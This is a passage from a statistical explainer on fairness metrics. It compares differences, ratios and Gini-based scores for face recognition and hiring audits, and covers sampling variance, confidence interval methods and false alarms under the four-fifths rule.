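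The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses differences between groups' error rates. D_m is the highest false match rate of any group minus the lowest, D_n is the same difference for false non-match rates, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much false matches matter.

- Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − (α × D_m + (1 − α) × D_n)

The Inequity Rate, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses two ratios. R_m is the highest group false match rate divided by the lowest, and R_n is the same ratio for false non-matches. A score of 1 means the groups have equal error rates.

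- Inequity Rate = R_m^α × R_n^(1 − α)

Here too 1 means equality, but larger values are worse and there is no upper end.

*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) applies both scores to error rates that NIST published in 2019 for 126 algorithms, each tested on police mugshots of eight groups defined by race and sex. One algorithm used as an illustration had false match rates from 0.001% to about 0.05%, and false non-match rates from 1.29% to 6.54%. D_m is therefore 0.00049 and D_n is 0.0525, more than a hundred times larger. With α at 0.5, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is 0.9735. If the algorithm's false match rates had been identical in all eight groups, the score would have been 0.9738.

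The same thing happened across the whole data set. With equal weights, more than 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1, and the score was in practice 1 minus the gap in false non-match rates. Disparities in false matches typically contributed half of the total only once α reached 0.99 (0.991 for the illustrative algorithm). A tester who sets α to 0.5 to treat both errors as equally serious gives the false match gap only about 1% of the influence on the score. Howard and colleagues point out that nobody had documented this, and that a tester who cares about false matches would have to choose an α between 0.99 and 1.

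False matches can matter even when they are rare, because a search of a large database makes a great many comparisons. Over a million comparisons, rates of 0.001% and 0.05% produce 10 and 500 false matches. A false match can also have much worse consequences than a missed match. Reports in the summer of 2020 described three wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, all of Black men. The problem with the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is that it adds two gaps on different scales, not that it uses subtraction. Its weight α therefore has to express a moral judgment and convert between the scales at the same time.

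The Inequity Rate does not need the conversion. With equal weights, the illustrative algorithm scores about 16, because R_m is about 50 and R_n about 5. Across the 126 algorithms, scores at equal weights ran from 2.4 to 26.4, and changing α visibly affected them. But if the lowest false match rate had been 0.0001% instead of 0.001%, the illustrative algorithm's score would have more than tripled, to about 50, with hardly any change in the number of people affected. If any group has an error rate of zero, the score cannot be calculated. The highest score in the study at any weight was 63.1, but another set of algorithms could exceed it, so the same score can mean different things in different studies.

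Howard and colleagues proposed a compromise based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n groups with error rates x_1 to x_n and average x̄, it is

- G = n/(n − 1) × (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all pairs i, j) / (2 × n² × x̄)

G is 0 when all rates are equal and 1 when one group has all the errors. Howard and colleagues' score, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), is α times the G of the false match rates plus (1 − α) times the G of the false non-match rates. G has no units, so it puts rare and common errors on similar scales, and it can still be calculated when one group has no errors. GARBE was the only one of the three scores to meet all of Howard and colleagues' criteria for a readable measure, though they wrote both the criteria and the score. They also admit that it is easy to game. For example, error counts of 5, 5 and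 10 give a G of 0.25, but merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, which lowers G to 0.

With only two groups, G is the difference between the rates divided by their sum, which depends only on their ratio. The screening tool's rates of 10% and 5% give a G of 5/15, or 0.33, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would give the same value. Like the ratio, G therefore doesn't reflect how many people are affected. For the police software's Black and white false positive rates, G is 0.63 at a threshold of 0.7, where 51.0% of searches for Black volunteers produced false positives. At a threshold of 0.85, where 0.6% did, G is 1, the worst possible value.

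### Reporting both

According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), the 2024 international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 19795-10, calls for both differences and ratios for each type of error and prescribes no single score. Marcel was one of the two researchers who proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, and this later paper follows the standard by reporting the difference and the ratio, along with a Gini coefficient and a fourth measure.

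A study by Öztürk and colleagues shows why a tester needs more than the ratio. They asked general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text to rate, from 0 to 100, the likelihood that two photographs showed the same person. On a benchmark called IJB-C, five models could run at a strict setting that allowed a false match rate of 0.1%. For all five, the ratio between the highest and lowest rates among ethnic groups was infinite, while the difference was only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

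Sample size explains much of this. The test included 670 comparisons between African faces, 700 between South Asian faces and 800 between East Asian faces. Even if every one of those pairs had shown two different people, an error rate of 0.1% would have produced less than one expected false match in each group, so at least one group was very likely to have none. The fourth measure, the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, was also infinite for all five models, because a geometric mean is zero if any group's rate is zero. Öztürk and colleagues describe this measure as more stable than the ratio because it pools every group. The Gini coefficient stayed finite. For two of the models it was 0.75, the maximum for four groups in the version they used, which omits the n/(n − 1) correction. Those models' false matches all fell in one ethnic group, but there may have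 been only a handful of them.

The ratio also misleads when error rates are high, because a system that guesses has similar error rates for every group. On a second benchmark, the model with the ratio nearest to parity, 1.10, was wrong about 49% of the time at the threshold where its two error rates were equal.

### When a count is zero

Zeros also occur in ordinary hiring audits, because a small group can have no positives even when the outcome is fairly common. If each of n people independently has the same chance p of a positive result, the group has no positives with probability (1 − p)^n. For the 40 applicants in group B, this is 0.95^40, or 13%, if their true rate is 5%, and 1.5% if it is 10%, the same as group A's.

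The probability that a group of n people with true rate p has no positives is close to e^(−np), so the group's size matters only through np, the expected number of positives. A group of 4,000 people with a true rate of 0.05% would have two positives on average, the same as group B, and would have none about as often. Group B's zero does not show that its true rate is zero, since even a true rate of 7.2% would leave a group of 40 without positives one time in 20.

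If only group A has positives, the ratio is 0 whether the process advances 2% of group A or 90%. If only group B has positives, the ratio requires division by zero and is undefined, or infinite by convention. If neither group has any, the ratio is 0/0, which has no value even by convention. The difference is always defined, but it is zero when neither group has positives, and an auditor might mistake this for parity even though the data contain no information about the ratio.

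Toolkits handle division by zero differently. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, so the denominator is zero only when no group has any positives. AIF360, an open-source toolkit that IBM developed, divides the rate of the group the user labels unprivileged by the rate of the group labeled privileged. If the privileged group's rate is zero, AIF360 returns 0 with a warning by default, but the user can set it to return 0 without a warning, or 1. In the table, group A is the privileged group.

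| Positives in group A (of 1,000) | Positives in group B (of 40) | Difference | Fairlearn's ratio | AIF360's ratio, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −5 points | 0 | 0, with a warning |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no documented value | 0, with a warning |

In the second row, the tool advanced only members of group B, but an analyst who sees AIF360's 0 in a spreadsheet, without the warning, would conclude that the tool shuts out group B. With the option set to 1, AIF360 would report this result as perfect parity. Fairlearn's 0 is correct by its own definition, since one group did get nothing, but it does not identify which group. Under AIF360's default, an automated check that fails any ratio below 0.8 would fail the tool in all three rows, including the third, where there is nothing to compare.

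Confidence intervals do not necessarily help. Fairlearn can calculate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculating the measure each time. If all 40 members of a group have negative results, no sample will contain a positive from that group. The ratio is therefore 0 every time, and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if there were no uncertainty. Statisticians often avoid the problem by adding a small constant to each count.

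The difference can also reach an extreme value by chance, even though it is always defined. An 18-person example in Fairlearn's guide compares three groups on the share of actual positives that a model catches and the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. The reported difference is 1.0, the largest possible, and the reported ratio is 0.0. Both values come from the false positive rates. One group has only one person who should have been rejected, and the model got that person right. Another group has two, and the model got both wrong. If the model had also been wrong about the person in the first group, the difference would have been 0.33 and the ratio 0.67.

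### A reference group of 69 documents

Some researchers respond to this instability by dropping the ratio. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested whether a training penalty aimed at stereotypes would make a language model fairer. The model reads judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claims were violated. The researchers had no data on the applicants, so they put a document in the protected group if it contained any of 40 gendered words, such as "woman", "father" or "he". That put 931 of the 1,000 test documents in the protected group and left 69 in the reference group, whose rate is the denominator of the ratio. The comparison is odd because the keywords cover men as well as women, and the researchers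 acknowledge that the grouping is a poor proxy for gender.

El Kacemi and colleagues trained each version of the model five times from different random starting points. The average ratio was 2.44 without the penalty and 3.56 with it, while the average difference barely changed, from 0.149 to 0.156. The ratio also varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.73 under the penalty. They drew no conclusion from the ratio and relied on differences, which showed no improvement. For ethnicity, where keywords put 136 documents in the protected group and 864 in the reference group, the ratio hardly changed, from 1.54 to 1.48.

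A single prediction can cause such swings when a group has only 69 documents. Suppose that, for a hypothetical article, the model predicts a violation in 10% of the protected documents and in one of the 69 others. The ratio is 6.9 and the difference is 8.6 points. If a retrained model predicts a violation in one more of the 69, the ratio halves to 3.45, while the difference only falls to 7.1 points.

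The ratio was too unstable for the conclusions the researchers needed, so it made sense to set it aside. But the difference can also be imprecise. In the one training run for which they published full results, the gap for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, was 32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 to 43. The average difference also depends mostly on common outcomes, as the Fairness Discrepancy Rate does. In that run, Article 6 and the right to property supplied 56% of the total across the seven articles in the average, while the right to life and freedom of expression, which come up much less often, together supplied 4%. If the penalty had doubled the gaps for both of those rarer rights, the average difference would have risen only from 0.164 to 0.171.

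## Sampling variance of the difference and of the ratio

The ratio and the difference both vary by chance from one batch of applicants to the next. *Sampling variance* measures how much an estimate varies in this way while the process stays the same. Its square root, the *standard error*, is easier to read because it has the same units as the estimate. An auditor can calculate both from four counts. For the screening tool, these are 100 out of 1,000 in group A and 2 out of 40 in group B.

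### The variance of the difference

The usual model treats applicants as independent, each with the same chance p of a positive result. The count of positives then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. To find the variance, score each positive as 1 and each negative as 0. The average score is p. A positive lies 1 − p above the average and a negative lies p below it, so the average squared distance is

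- p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides this variance by n, so the measured rate x/n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent. The variances of independent errors add up, even when the auditor subtracts one estimate from the other. Therefore

- variance of the difference = p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B

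Auditors estimate the variance of the difference from the measured rates. For the screening tool, group A contributes 0.1 × 0.9/1,000, or 0.00009, and group B contributes 0.05 × 0.95/40, or 0.00119. The total is 0.00128, so the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. Group B accounts for 93% of the variance, so adding a million applicants to group A would lower the standard error only to 3.4 points.

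A 95% confidence interval is a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. For the difference of 5 points, it runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the tool may slightly favor group B or badly disadvantage it.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the same variance and shows that the distribution of the estimated difference approaches a bell curve as the groups grow. It also shows that, for a fixed total number of people, the variance is smallest when each group's size is proportional to its √(p(1 − p)). At the tool's rates, 1,040 applicants would split into about 602 from group A and 438 from group B, and the standard error would fall from 3.6 points to 1.6. An auditor can choose this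 split when commissioning new data, but not when working from an employer's existing records.

The formula assumes that observations are independent. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how far audit results depend on a computer's numerical settings, includes a comparison of hospital patients by race with groups of 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. Two readmissions of the same patient tend to resemble each other, so the 31 readmissions carry less information than 31 from different patients would, and the formula gives too small a standard error. Boston's hair tests have the same problem, because the department tested its officers every year.

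Survey data need another adjustment because each household may represent a different number of households in the population, and analysts weight it accordingly. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* replaces 1/n in the formula with the sum of the squared weights, where the weights add up to 1. That sum equals 1/n when the weights are equal and is larger otherwise, so unequal weights increase the variance.

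### The variance of the log ratio

The ratio is harder to handle because it divides one noisy number by another. The *log ratio*, the natural logarithm of the disparate impact ratio, replaces this division with a subtraction, the log of group B's rate minus the log of group A's. On this scale, parity is at 0, and halving and doubling are equally far from it. Because the log ratio is a difference, the auditor needs only the variance of the logarithm of a single measured rate.

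Statisticians get this from the *delta method*, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the true value. Near a rate p, the logarithm has a slope of 1/p, so a small error in the rate becomes an error 1/p times as large in its logarithm. An error of one percentage point therefore matters five times as much at a rate of 2% as at 10%. Multiplying an error by 1/p multiplies its variance by 1/p², which gives

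- variance of ln(x/n) ≈ p(1 − p)/n × 1/p² = (1 − p)/(np)

Here np is the expected count of positives. With the observed count x in its place, the expression becomes 1/x − 1/n. Adding the two groups gives

- variance of the log ratio ≈ 1/x_A − 1/n_A + 1/x_B − 1/n_B

For the screening tool, the variance of the log ratio is 0.01 − 0.001 + 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.484, and the standard error is 0.70. The log of 0.5 is −0.69, so the 95% interval runs from −2.06 to 0.67 on the log scale, or from 0.13 to 1.96 as a ratio. The interval is lopsided around 0.5 because equal distances on the log scale are equal multiples of the ratio, here a factor of 3.9 each way. The tool may advance group B at anywhere from about an eighth of group A's rate to nearly twice that rate.

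Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the term 1/x_B, which is 0.5 because group B had two positives. For a given number of positives, the size of the group hardly matters. If group B had 4,000 applicants and still only two positives, its contribution to the variance would be 0.4998 instead of 0.475, so the ratio would be slightly noisier even though the group was a hundred times as large. Group B's contribution to the standard error of the difference, however, would fall from 3.4 points to 0.035. The National Physical Laboratory's ratio of 138 had this problem, since it most likely depended on one false match among the white volunteers. With a single positive, the standard error on the log scale is about 1, so the 95% interval runs from about one-seventh of the estimated ratio to seven times it.

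To estimate the ratio precisely, an auditor should therefore include more people from the group with the lower rate. At the tool's rates, the best split of 1,040 applicants for estimating the log ratio is about 424 from group A and 616 from group B, which gives a standard error of 0.23. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* takes the same rule of thumb from the statistician H. Cho, who calculated the sample sizes needed to estimate a ratio. With true rates of 60% and 40%, estimating the ratio of 1.5 to within 0.3 takes 208 people in the group with the higher rate and 260 in the other.

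The straight line approximates the logarithm well only when errors are small compared with the rate. With two positives in group B, the errors are too large. One more positive would raise the ratio to 0.75, and one fewer would lower it to 0.25. The delta method treats both changes as steps of 0.5 on the log scale, but the actual steps are 0.41 up and 0.69 down. The approximation fails completely at a count of zero, which has no logarithm.

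### Comparing an estimate with its own standard error

The widths of the two intervals are not comparable because their units differ, although the ratio's interval, from 0.13 to 1.96, looks much less informative than the difference's, from −2 to +12 points. An auditor can instead compare how many standard errors each estimate lies from parity. The difference lies 1.4 standard errors from 0, and the log ratio lies 1.0. Both distances are less than 1.96 standard errors, so neither interval excludes parity.

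The remaining discrepancy between 1.4 and 1.0 comes mostly from the approximations. Both formulas use group B's measured rate of 5%, which rests on two people. If the tool treated the groups alike, the best estimate of their common rate would be 102/1,040, or 9.8%. At that rate the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, and the measured gap is again only about 1.0 standard error.

The table keeps the ratio at 0.5, with 1,000 people in each group, and makes the outcome steadily rarer.

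| Rates in A and B | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | Difference: standard errors from parity | Log ratio: standard errors from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 2.0 points | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 10% and 5% | 1.2 points | 0.17 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.54 points | 0.38 | 0.24 to 1.06 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
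| 0.4% and 0.2% | 0.24 points | 0.86 | 0.09 to 2.72 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

From the first row to the last, the standard error of the difference falls to an eighth of its initial size, while that of the log ratio grows almost twelvefold. A reader who saw only one of these columns would misjudge how the audit's precision changes. The last two columns show that the evidence of a disparity weakens at nearly the same pace on both measures. As outcomes get rarer, the standard error of the difference shrinks, but the true difference shrinks faster.

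Boston's hair tests show that a ratio can have a wide interval even when the evidence of a disparity is strong. The department's counts give a ratio of 4.7, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 7.3, and a difference of 1.03 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.38. The ratio's interval looks much wider, but the log ratio is 6.8 standard errors from parity, compared with 5.6 for the difference.

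The same arithmetic casts doubt on some advice for small data sets. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues trained 200 language models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They trained each model on a different random sample, with 50 samples at each of four sizes from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. In the small samples, some of the gender gaps changed sign from one sample to the next. The demographic parity difference varied least, and they recommend it for small data sets.

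They attribute the stability of the parity difference to its use of everyone the model labels a surgeon, including those who are not surgeons. The rarity of that label probably matters more, because it keeps the difference from ever being large. A sample of 10,000 left 3,000 biographies for testing, and the models labeled about 41 of them as surgeons, a rate of 1.4%, which makes p(1 − p) about 0.013. For the competing measure, the share of real surgeons whom the model recognizes, p(1 − p) can be as high as 0.25, and each test set held only about 15 women surgeons.

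### The upward bias of the ratio

Chance errors in the estimated difference cancel out over many batches, so its average is the true difference. The average of the estimated ratio is too high because the rate in its denominator is noisy. Suppose the reference group has 40 people and a true rate of 10%, so that it has four positives on average. Having two positives instead of four would double the ratio, while having six would lower it by only a third.

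To find the size of the bias, write the measured rate of group A as p_A × (1 + e), where e is the relative error. Dividing by 1 + e is approximately the same as multiplying by 1 − e + e². Over many batches e averages zero, but e² averages the relative variance of the rate, which is (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A). So

- average of the estimated ratio ≈ true ratio × (1 + (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A))

With 1,000 people at a rate of 10%, the bias is 0.9/100, or under 1%. With 40 people at the same rate, it is 0.9/4, or about 22%. The formula understates the bias at that size, because the average ratio over all possible counts, excluding the 1.5% of batches with no positives, is actually 30% too high.

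A few very large ratios pull up the average, but a single estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. In the example with 40 people, 42% of batches have fewer than four positives and 37% have more. The bias matters most to an analyst who averages ratios over many departments or sites, because adding more of them does not remove it. If the compared group has the lower true rate, the bias moves the average toward parity and hides part of the disadvantage; if it has the higher true rate, the bias exaggerates the disparity. The ratios that El Kacemi and colleagues averaged over five training runs could have the same bias, because noise from training affected the denominator.

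Taking logarithms reduces the bias. Each group then contributes a bias of only half this size, and the two contributions have opposite signs, so they cancel if the groups have the same size and rate. The statistician Karl Pearson warned against ratio estimates in 1897 because of their bias.

### Wald, log, score and bootstrap intervals

Statisticians judge an interval method by its *coverage*, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value. To calculate it exactly for a given pair of true rates and group sizes, they list every possible pair of counts, construct the interval for each, and add up the probabilities of the pairs whose intervals contain the true value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) did this for the methods in common use in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*. Four of these methods give the following intervals for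 the screening tool.

| Method | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −2.0 to 12.0 | −0.18 to 1.18 |
| Katz's log method | not applicable | 0.13 to 1.96 |
| Score | −6.6 to 9.3 | 0.14 to 1.68 |
| Bootstrap | about −3 to 11 | 0 to about 1.3 |

The *Wald* interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the measured rates in the variance formula. Its upper end for the difference, 12 points, is impossible if the tool advances 10% of group A, because the tool would then have to advance −2% of group B. Fagerland and colleagues found that with ten people in each group, the interval's coverage was mostly 92% to 94% instead of 95%, and lower for rates below 5%. Coverage generally came close to 95% only with 100 people in each group, and it was worse when the groups were unequal in size. If neither group has a positive, the interval has zero width.

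There are two simple fixes. Agresti and Caffo's method adds one success and one failure to each group before applying the Wald formula, which gives an interval of −5.1 to 10.9 points for the tool. Newcombe's method combines separate, more reliable intervals for each group's rate and gives −6.6 to 9.1 points. Fagerland and colleagues prefer Newcombe's interval when each group has more than 30 people. For smaller groups, they prefer an exact method that needs specialized software.

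A Wald interval can also be computed for the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) proved the limit theorem behind it in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*. They write the ratio as a function of four averages: for each group, the share of all records that belong to it and the share of all records that are both in that group and positive. The delta method then gives a σ such that √n × (estimated ratio − true ratio)/σ approaches a standard normal distribution as the total number of records n grows. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√n. In large samples σ/√n equals the ratio times the standard error of the log ratio, so the theorem agrees with the formula that uses the four counts.

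The theorem lets auditors calculate a confidence interval for the ratio. Besse and colleagues calculated a ratio of 0.77 by national origin in loan data from a German bank, which fails the four-fifths rule. The interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so they concluded that the data could not show that the ratio was below 0.8. The data also could not show that it was above 0.8, but they do rule out parity. For COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, the ratio between non-white and white defendants was 0.71, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.74, entirely below 0.8. However, the theorem only covers large samples. COMPAS had 7,214 records, but for the screening tool the same method gives a lower end of −0.18, which is impossible for a ratio of rates.

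*Katz's log method* applies the Wald formula to the log ratio and converts the ends of the interval back to ratios, so they are never negative. Fagerland and colleagues found its intervals wider than necessary in small samples and advise against it with fewer than 75 people in each group. An earlier study by Price and Bonett had found the opposite, with coverage far below 95%. The results differ because of samples in which one group has no positives and the method gives no interval. Fagerland and colleagues counted those as intervals from zero to infinity, which always contain the true ratio. When they excluded those samples, they got Price and Bonett's result.

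The *score* method calculates a separate standard error for each candidate value of the ratio. It finds the pair of true rates that best fits the data under that candidate, then calculates the standard error from those rates. The interval contains every candidate whose prediction is within 1.96 standard errors of the data. The same procedure works for the difference. For the tool, it removes the impossible 12 points and extends the interval further on the other side of parity.

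Using score intervals for both measures also stops them from contradicting each other. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide to statistical software, explains that score intervals always match a chi-squared test, excluding parity exactly when the test finds a significant disparity. The guide describes two slightly different versions of the test, so the intervals for the difference and the ratio have to use the same one.

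The Wald interval for a difference and the Katz interval for a ratio can contradict each other, as they do in a clinical trial of 68 children who received a second dose of epinephrine because their hearts had not restarted. Of the 34 who received the standard dose, seven were alive after 24 hours, compared with one of the 34 who received a high dose. The Wald interval for the difference runs from 2.9 to 32 points and excludes parity, but the Katz interval for the ratio of 7 runs from 0.91 to 54 and includes it. The score intervals both exclude parity, running from 2.8 to 34 points for the difference and from 1.21 to 43 for the ratio. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the score interval for ratios at every sample size. However, its coverage can fall well short of 95% when the groups differ in size and the rates are low. Both conditions hold for the screening tool, so the upper end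 of its interval, 1.68, may be too low.

The *bootstrap* interval is the middle 95% of the resampled results. It needs no variance formula, so it suits complicated measures, but it can only draw on the positives in the data. Group B has no positives in 13% of its resamples, so the ratio's interval starts at 0. Its upper end, about 1.3, is well below the score method's 1.68. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes empirical likelihood, which needs neither variance formulas nor repeated resampling. For small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian inference instead of the bell curve.

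The choice of method matters less as the counts grow. The guide to R gives the example of a trial in which 36 of 154 patients responded to a drug and 12 of 77 to a placebo, a ratio of 1.5. Katz's interval is 0.83 to 2.71, the score interval is 0.85 to 2.73 and the bootstrap interval is 0.88 to 2.93. Only the Wald interval for the untransformed ratio differs much from the others, at 0.61 to 2.39.

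Small differences between interval methods still change some conclusions. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* applied five methods to trials meant to show that one antibiotic is not worse than another by more than a set margin. The typical Wald interval was 13.0 percentage points wide, against 13.6 for the Miettinen–Nurminen method, a score interval. Of 216 comparisons, 170 succeeded by the Wald method and 165 by the Miettinen–Nurminen method.

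Reporting an interval probably matters more than which kind of interval an audit reports. *Same Model, Different People* puts bootstrap intervals around both differences and ratios, and marks verdicts whose interval contains the limit. Running the same models under different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals contained the limit of 0.05, and none of the 43 whose intervals did not. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports a similar result for different divisions of one data set into training and test portions. For one small group, the measured difference alone indicated a violation in about half of the divisions, while the verdict that took uncertainty into account was the same in all of them.

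In *Access Denied* (2025), cutting auditors' samples by 70% reduced the share of results inside the original 95% interval from 100% to 68%, on average. This is roughly what the variance formulas predict. With 30% of the people, standard errors grow by a factor of 1.8, so about 72% of estimates would fall inside that interval.

### The comparison in the fair-housing review

American courts see both measures, and lawyers sometimes mishandle the intervals. One method in the legal literature computes a separate confidence interval for each group's rate and checks whether the two overlap. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* shows why this is too strict. Suppose a policy affects 60% of 200 people in one group and 48% of 257 in another. The separate 95% intervals overlap, because the first group's starts at 53.2% and the second's ends at 54.1%. Yet the interval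 for the difference starts at 2.9 points, so it excludes parity. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two standard errors, while the correct formula adds the variances and takes the square root, which always gives a smaller number.

The review, published in 2023 in *Statistics and Public Policy*, also tested three methods on census survey data. Its example is a landlord who refuses tenants with federal rent vouchers. Only low-income households qualify for the vouchers, so the policy affects Black households more if a larger share of them have low incomes. The review made 1,500 comparisons between Black and white households, covering five income ranges in all 50 states at six confidence levels. For each, it calculated a one-sided lower bound for the difference, the ratio and the log ratio.

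The difference and log-ratio methods conflicted in 21 comparisons, or 1.4%. In each, the log-ratio bound was above 1, which indicates a disparity, while the difference bound was below 0, which does not. All 21 had samples of 10 to 52 households, most below 30. The direct ratio method agreed with the difference method every time. In the District of Columbia, with 1,263 Black and 1,345 white households, all three methods agreed.

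The agreement between the difference and the direct ratio is less reassuring than it looks, because algebra guarantees it. Let p_1 be the protected group's rate, p_2 the other group's, v_1 and v_2 their variances and r the ratio p_1/p_2. The number of standard errors from parity is then

- difference: (p_1 − p_2) / √(v_1 + v_2)
- direct ratio: (p_1 − p_2) / √(v_1 + r² × v_2)

When r is above 1, the direct ratio has the larger denominator, so it can never detect a disparity that the difference misses, but the log ratio can. When nearly all the noise comes from one small group, the log ratio lies more standard errors from parity than the difference if that group has the higher rate, and fewer if it has the lower rate. In the screening tool example, the small group has the lower rate, and the log ratio is 1.0 standard errors from parity while the difference is 1.4. The 21 conflicts are probably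 cases where the small group has the higher rate, since many states have few Black households in the survey and a larger share of those households have low incomes.

The review recommends the direct ratio for most samples, reasoning that courts favor the more conservative of two competing methods. For samples of about 50 or fewer, it recommends the log ratio because the direct ratio behaves erratically at those sizes. In 15 of the 21 conflicts, the direct ratio's lower bound was negative. The review thus recommends the log ratio at just the sample sizes where the log ratio contradicts the difference. The researchers admit they are unsure how to resolve this, because nobody had compared the accuracy of the two ratio methods across sample sizes.

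The 1,500 comparisons cannot settle the question because they come from only 250 pairs of samples, each tested at six confidence levels, and the true ratio is unknown in every pair. When the two methods conflict, one must be wrong about parity, but the conflict doesn't show which. Fagerland and colleagues' coverage calculations can show which method is wrong, and they favor the score interval, which the review cites but did not include in its comparison.

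## Fixed limits applied to small groups

A pass-or-fail audit treats measured rates as the true rates. The auditor compares their ratio with 0.8 or their difference with 0.1, regardless of group size. The audit can therefore raise a *false alarm*, where the measured disparity crosses the limit even though the true rates are equal.

### How often each limit raises a false alarm

Suppose the screening tool gives every applicant in both groups a 10% chance of advancing. For simplicity, assume group A's measured rate is exactly 10%, so that only group B's rate varies. The ratio then falls below 0.8 whenever group B's measured rate is below 8%. If group B has 40 applicants, this happens when three or fewer advance instead of the expected four, which has a binomial probability of 42%. With 400 applicants, it happens when 31 or fewer advance instead of the expected 40, and the probability is about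 7.5%.

In practice group A's rate varies too. With 1,000 applicants in group A and 40 in group B, the false alarm rate is about 37%, slightly below the original 42%, because group A sometimes does a little worse than 10% and three successes in group B are then enough to pass. If group A's rate is fixed at 10% and the auditor also flags ratios above 1.25, six or more successes in group B would fail too, which adds 21 percentage points to the 42%. Only batches with four or five successes would pass, so an unbiased tool would fail 63% of its audits.

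The difference limit, by contrast, could never flag a disadvantage to group B, even if the tool rejected all 40, because the difference cannot exceed group A's rate. It could only flag an advantage to group B, when nine or more of the 40 advanced, which happens 1.5% of the time.

The table gives the chance that each limit wrongly flags a disadvantage to group B, again assuming group A's measured rate equals the true rate.

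| True rate in both groups | Ratio below 0.8, 40 people | Difference above 10 points, 40 people | Ratio below 0.8, 400 people | Difference above 10 points, 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | impossible | 31% | impossible |
| 10% | 42% | impossible | 7.5% | impossible |
| 50% | 7.7% | 7.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.04% | 1.5% | almost never | almost never |

At a rate of 50%, the two limits coincide and flag the same batches. Below 50%, the ratio limit raises more false alarms, and above 50%, the difference limit does.

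The pattern follows from the distance between the true rate p and the limit, measured in standard errors of group B's rate. The ratio limit is 0.2 × p below the true rate and the difference limit is 0.1 below it. Dividing each by √(p(1 − p)/n) gives

- ratio limit: 0.2 × √(np/(1 − p)) standard errors away
- difference limit: 0.1 × √(n/(p(1 − p))) standard errors away

The first distance depends mostly on np, the expected count of positives. A false alarm rate of 5% corresponds to a distance of about 1.64 standard errors. For the ratio limit, reaching that distance takes about 68 people in group B if the true rate is 50%, about 610 if it is 10% and about 3,300 if it is 2%. For uncommon outcomes, an auditor therefore needs more than 60 expected positives in the smaller group before a ratio below 0.8 is unusual for a fair process. The difference limit never needs more than 68 people, but at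 low rates this is because it flags nobody.

### When one or two decisions reverse the result

A false alarm rate describes many batches, but an employer usually has only one, and its result may depend on a few decisions. Swapping one hire would reverse the finding for the smaller of Raghavan and Kim's two firms, which had ten applicants of each sex. The larger firm, which hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, would need three swaps to satisfy the four-fifths rule and eight to violate it in the other direction.

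The smaller firm could not have met the four-fifths rule, even by choosing its hires by lottery. With five jobs to fill from two groups of ten, the closest it could come to equal hiring rates was three hires from one group and two from the other, a ratio of 0.67. A lottery for 50 jobs at the larger firm would still violate the rule, against one sex or the other, about two times in five.

The screening tool's ratio is nearly as fragile. If the tool had advanced one more applicant from group B and one fewer from group A, the ratio would have risen from 0.5 to 0.76. Two such swaps would have eliminated the disparity, with rates of 10% for group B and 9.8% for group A.

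### What the Guidelines say about small numbers

The EEOC (1978) and its partner agencies anticipated this problem. Section 4D of their Guidelines makes an exception for gaps based on small numbers. It also allows the agencies to consider further evidence when the numbers indicate adverse impact but are too small to be reliable. They may look at how the procedure performed over a longer period, or at its effects when others used it in the same way in similar circumstances.

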